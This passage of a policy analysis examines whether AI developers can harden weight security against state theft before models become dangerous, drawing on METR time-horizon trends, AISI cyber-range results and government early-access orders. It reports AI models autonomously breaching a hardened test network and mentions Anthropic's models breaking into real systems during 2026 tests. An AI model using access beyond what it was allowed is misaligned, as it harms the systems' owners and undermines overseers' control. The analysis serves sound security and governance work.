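| 20 | 18% |

The 1% is a guess, and a company could vet 20 people more carefully than 200. The table still helps explain why some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people. Others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic, but limiting access would be much easier at a site that only runs one model.

IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a small pilot to test the feasibility and cost of such a site. A developer could probably have the site ready long before a full SL5 training centre, and it would suit a government or a small research team that needed a dangerous model for limited work. It would be much less useful to a developer that wanted to sell the model to millions of people or use it to train the next one.

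The developer would also have to train the model somewhere else first. A state with access to the training centre could copy the weights before they reached the secure site, so the training centre would need strong protection too.

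## Whether hardening can keep pace with AI progress

If a developer needs two years to protect its training centre against states, it has to start two years before it trains a model that a state would badly want. Under harden on trigger, a test result should tell the developer when to start. Its managers then need time to accept the result and agree on a response, so the plan fails if

decision delay + hardening time > warning time.

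Past upgrades give a fair idea of how long hardening takes. Twitter handed out security keys in three months, and Anthropic took between seven and 20 months to prepare for attacks by criminals. Protection against the most capable states probably takes years. It is harder to estimate how much warning organizations will have, because that depends on how fast AI improves.

### How fast AI is improving

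METR tracks AI progress by giving models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and timing skilled people on the same tasks. A model's task length, which METR calls its time horizon, is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can do. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

In March 2025 the best models had a task length of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months.

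At the newer pace, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t ÷ 3.6) over *t* months. A developer can use this formula to work out how far below the dangerous level its models must be when it starts hardening its security.

| Hardening time | Growth in task length meanwhile | Task length at the start, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 82% |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 56% |
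| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 31% |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 10% |
| 24 months | 100-fold | 1% |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do a month of skilled work, or about 167 hours. The month is invented, and the right figure could be much higher or lower. Starting from 27 hours, public models would reach it in

3.6 × log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 9.5 months,

or around September 2027. A developer with a six-month upgrade would have to start when task length reached 53 hours, in about March. If its managers needed two months to decide, the trigger would have to go off at 36 hours, in early January.

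To finish on time, a two-year upgrade would have had to start when models' task-completion time horizon was 1.6 hours. Models passed that point in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was added to the chart in August 2025. A developer that began the two-year upgrade in November 2026 would finish more than 14 months late.

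### Why task length is only a rough guide to danger

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Dangerous work may be easier or harder than these tasks. A model that coaches a novice through making a biological weapon mainly needs knowledge of biology, so it could be dangerous even if it can complete only short tasks. A model that automates AI research would have to choose what to work on, which METR's older tasks hardly test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI in its November update, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

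A 50% success rate also obscures how much a model's reliability varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A hacker who can choose among many targets may need only the kinds of task the model reliably completes, while a company that wants to automate a whole research project needs the rest as well.

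The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with more allowance for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date when AI reaches a given task length by about four months, which is most of the warning time for a six-month upgrade. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as easy for AI as those that take 30, so models could move through that range quickly. Current models are well past that range, so the finding matters more for interpreting the old trend than for projecting the present one.

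A bigger disagreement is over how much any of this applies to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on tasks that employees at OpenAI and Google had given to AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that one would expect from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 times the length OpenAI measured and 41 times the length Google measured. Even with no difference in growth, a 33-fold gap is worth

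3.6 × log₂ 33 ≈ 18 months.

With those 18 months, the two-year upgrade in the example above would finish nearly four months early instead of 14 months late. Naam also argues that the real-world figure is growing more slowly, which would leave even more time. His ratios depend on a conversion from one benchmark to another, and an AI may fail at a messy office task for reasons that would not stop a hacker. Still, a developer worried about automated research should probably give more weight to AI's performance on real work at the company than to its performance on METR's tasks.

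### If the trend bends

A plan can still work despite a fairly large error in the trend if the upgrade is short, but not if it is long. The table shows the point at which an upgrade would have to start for three doubling times: METR's old estimate, its new estimate, and half the new one.

| Doubling time | Start of a 6-month upgrade | Start of a 24-month upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About half the dangerous level | An eleventh |
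| 3.6 months | A third | A hundredth |
| 1.8 months | A tenth | A ten-thousandth |

A developer that planned a two-year upgrade around the seven-month figure, and then met the 3.6-month one, would have only about a year.

Some evidence suggests a further speed-up. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, according to a summary by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shortened its estimated doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability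 is speeding past earlier projections*.

An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, described growth of about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November, though it may come in 2027.

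People who study the trend closely have also underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who soon afterwards joined METR, guessed that the best task length at the end of the year would be 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) acknowledges that within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer that sets its trigger by such a forecast should leave a wide margin.

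### Attackers improve during the upgrade

Hardening also has to keep up with attackers, who can use AI too. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, follows many of the practices security professionals recommend, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

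AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result is weak evidence about a company whose security staff are watching for intruders. The improvement was smaller on harder problems in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 39% for GPT-6 Astra and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hard challenges, and neither model solved any at the next level up.

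But the speed of the change matters a great deal for upgrades. A company that designed its defences in April and finished them in December would have planned for AI that could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network, but would then face AI that could always break into a hardened one, at least when undefended. The final test in the definition of hardening time should therefore use the attackers' newest tools, and a developer that fails it has more work to do.

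AISI estimated that in 2025, models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading companies' best models at hacking, and it has since found a smaller gap. If an organization takes two years to upgrade its security, criminals will therefore probably get free tools during that time that are at least as good as the best ones available when the work began. This makes RAND's scale less reliable, because it links an attacker's skill to money and staff. A gang that can rent or download expert hacking ability for a few hundred dollars may be able to do things that RAND expected only from states.

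### How much warning a developer really gets

A trigger takes effect when a test detects a capability, which may be well after the model acquired it. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed up to six months between full tests, and the length of tasks that models can complete now grows about threefold in that time. METR's measurements take at least one or two weeks, and it skips some models.

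Tests can also become too easy. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI tried them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A developer that had chosen Zero Energy as its trigger would have had no partial warning, because the results went straight from no successes to success on every attempt.

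Progress comes in jumps because developers release one model at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a task length of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12. If those estimates are right, one release covered as much ground as

3.6 × log₂(12 ÷ 5) ≈ 4.5 months

of the present trend. If the trigger was meant to give six months of warning and the model jumped past it by that much, only six weeks would remain.

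People may disagree about what the test showed even after it is done. This happened with METR's study of Anthropic, although METR had far better access than outsiders usually get. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it. In October Anthropic had written that its systems could plausibly reach its threshold for dramatically faster research as soon as early 2027. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought after reading METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

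OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty about its threshold for hacking. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level. It also said it had scaled up its security controls and the testing of its safeguards. By acting without waiting for certainty, OpenAI avoided a long argument over proof, but it was still strengthening its controls when the model already existed.

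These delays add up. Suppose a developer sets its trigger at a tenth of the dangerous level, which should give it 12 months' warning. If the next test comes three months after the model crosses the trigger and takes two weeks to run, the warning time falls to eight and a half months. If managers then spend two months arguing, six and a half remain for the upgrade. The developer would have just enough time for a six-month project and far too little to construct a secure building.

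### Early government access

A US executive order signed in June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is meant to create some warning time. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers then give the government up to 30 days of access to covered models before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

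The length of tasks AI can complete grows by about a fifth in 30 days and by nearly four-fifths in 90, so neither period makes much difference to a slow upgrade. Early access could help defenders of banks and power grids find and patch flaws, though organizations typically still have about a third of their known exploited flaws unpatched after four weeks. In *A Buffer Is Not a Cure*, Rob T. Lee of the security training organization SANS compares the window to a hurricane warning, which gives people time to board up their windows but does not stop the storm. He also doubts that the government and developers can keep early access from adversaries, because North Korean operatives have taken remote jobs at Western companies.

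The 30 days come too late for a developer trying to protect its own weights, because they start when the model is finished. The classified tests could be more useful, since a government threshold would be harder for a company to reinterpret than its own, and the tests can include attacks that no company knows about. But the arrangement is voluntary. The government finalized its testing framework in August and still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not judge how early the threshold would be triggered. On 29 September the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented both as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

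### The case for waiting

Hardening early is expensive and slows research, and some of the money would be wasted because AI chips soon go out of date. A developer that hardens early when its competitors don't may also fall behind them.

A developer that waits can also make a better choice about what to build. Between 2024 and 2026 RAND came to think that companies could build SL5 sites for running finished models, so a company that started building in 2024 might have built the wrong kind of site. The danger may also arrive later than expected, as may have happened with Anthropic's ASL-3 protections.

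These are good reasons for a developer to put off purchases it can make quickly. They are weaker for buildings and chips, where better information may arrive too late to use. Waiting a year for a better chip is worthwhile only if the chip will be available before the developer needs it.

### The case against waiting

The most obvious objection to waiting for a trigger is that some security work takes too long. A chip maker cannot finish a new design in six months, whatever the trigger. At the current pace of AI progress, a three-year hardware project would have to start when the length of tasks AI can complete was about a thousandth of the dangerous level.

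Commercial pressure also makes the plan less reliable. Once the trigger is reached, managers must spend heavily or delay a release just when they have a valuable new model and competitors close behind. Eight days before its stronger standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed its definition of the attackers it had to stop. The incentives to act earlier are also weak. Dean argued in 2025 that leading American developers gained more from giving many employees access to model weights than from locking the weights down, and that strong free models from China had made a theft less damaging. A company with those incentives will tend to reach its trigger with much of the easy work undone.

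A state may also steal a model before the trigger. The security professionals Dean polled strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. A spy who gets in before the trigger may still be there afterwards, as happened in the Manhattan Project.

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm the theft of a model still below the threshold would do. If the thief can only run the model, the harm may be small, and relying on ordinary security is a reasonable risk. But a state with enough chips can keep training a stolen model and may push it past the threshold without having done most of the work. Stolen know-how also remains useful for later development. The assumption that early thefts do little harm therefore looks doubtful for a developer well ahead of foreign competitors.

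### Moving the trigger earlier

A developer that finds its warning time too short can set the trigger lower. This works fairly well for a six-month upgrade, because a trigger at a third of the dangerous level is close enough to that level for tests to provide useful evidence about it. But a lower trigger causes more false alarms, and after a few of them managers may stop taking the trigger seriously or raise it again.

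For an upgrade that takes two years, the trigger would have to be set at a hundredth of the dangerous level. In the example with a month-long task, leading models passed that point in 2025, so the developer might as well start the upgrade now rather than wait for another test.

### Building ahead

A developer can instead do the slow work in advance, as the SL5 Task Force proposes. Even if the last steps take only six months, the developer has to set the trigger for them at no more than a third of the dangerous level, and lower if managers need time to decide.

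Designing a site, finding a government sponsor and getting security clearances for a few dozen people cost much less than filling a building with chips, so a developer could do them years ahead and lose little if the danger came late. It could also rehearse, as Anthropic has begun to do with its isolated network.

### Pausing until the work is done

Task length stops growing at a developer that pauses, so a long enough pause can allow time for any hardening. Competitors would keep advancing, however. In the six weeks of Anthropic's November delay, a competitor on the present trend would increase its task length by about 30%. Over two years the increase would be a hundredfold, so no company is likely to pause that long alone. If all the leading developers paused together, none would fall behind the others.

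The model that triggered the pause still needs protection while the pause lasts. If nobody needs to run it, staff can encrypt a copy, put the drives in a vault, split the key among several people and erase the weights from every server. This takes days and greatly reduces the ways to steal the model, but the developer earns nothing from the model while it is in the vault.

### Keeping the weights in fewer places

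A developer can harden its security faster if it keeps fewer copies of the model weights, because it has fewer buildings to secure and fewer people to vet. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company could interact with the weights in late 2024. In the scenario, China reaches SL5 a few months before the United States, partly because it has gathered its AI work into one zone while American data centres are spread across the country.

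A developer can limit its staff's access quickly. Reducing the number of data centres is harder, since a popular model may need chips at many sites to handle customer requests. The developer could restrict its most dangerous model to one or two sites and serve most customers with weaker ones. It would lose some revenue, but far less than in a full pause.

Fewer copies of the weights do little to protect the know-how used to make them.

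### Using AI to speed up hardening

AI can already do some of the software work very quickly. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors that hackers exploit. The program had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

A rewrite like this suits AI because engineers can check whether the new program behaves like the old one. AI could probably also speed up work like Google's on its long tail of old programs, and Microsoft already uses it to repair cloud services. Security fixes are harder to check than rewrites because a program can pass all its usual tests and still let an attacker in. This could have happened with the incomplete patches that Mierczuk and colleagues studied.

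Faster software work shortens the whole upgrade only if the software work was holding it up. For example, a developer might need 10 months of software changes, 8 months of vetting and 18 months of building. If three teams do these jobs at the same time, the upgrade takes 18 months, even if AI makes the software changes ten times faster. If one team does them one after another, the same speedup cuts the total from 36 months to 27.

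In *vetting*, AI can read records and sort simple cases from difficult ones. The government has begun to use it this way, but people still do the interviews and decide whom to trust. AI may help more by reducing how many people need access. Dean expected automated research to let a leading company cut the number of employees who know its most recent secrets from about 2,000 to 200, and then to 100. A developer could vet 100 people much more thoroughly than 2,000. But it would then depend on AI systems that had taken over the other employees' work and access, and Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026.

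AI speeds up construction and chip manufacturing even less. It can draft plans for secure rooms, check them against the rules and prepare the paperwork, which might save weeks or months where applicants now make many mistakes. It can also help engineers design a more secure chip. But builders still have to put up the walls, and a factory still has to make the chip. A developer can hire more builders and pay suppliers for priority with or without AI.

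Dean's estimate of 12 months to reach SL5 assumes AI that is better than any human at security. A state would badly want to steal an AI that capable, so the developer would get the AI's help at about the time it needed to have finished the upgrade. A developer could use weaker models now to clear its backlog of software repairs, while people work on the sites, the chips and the clearances.
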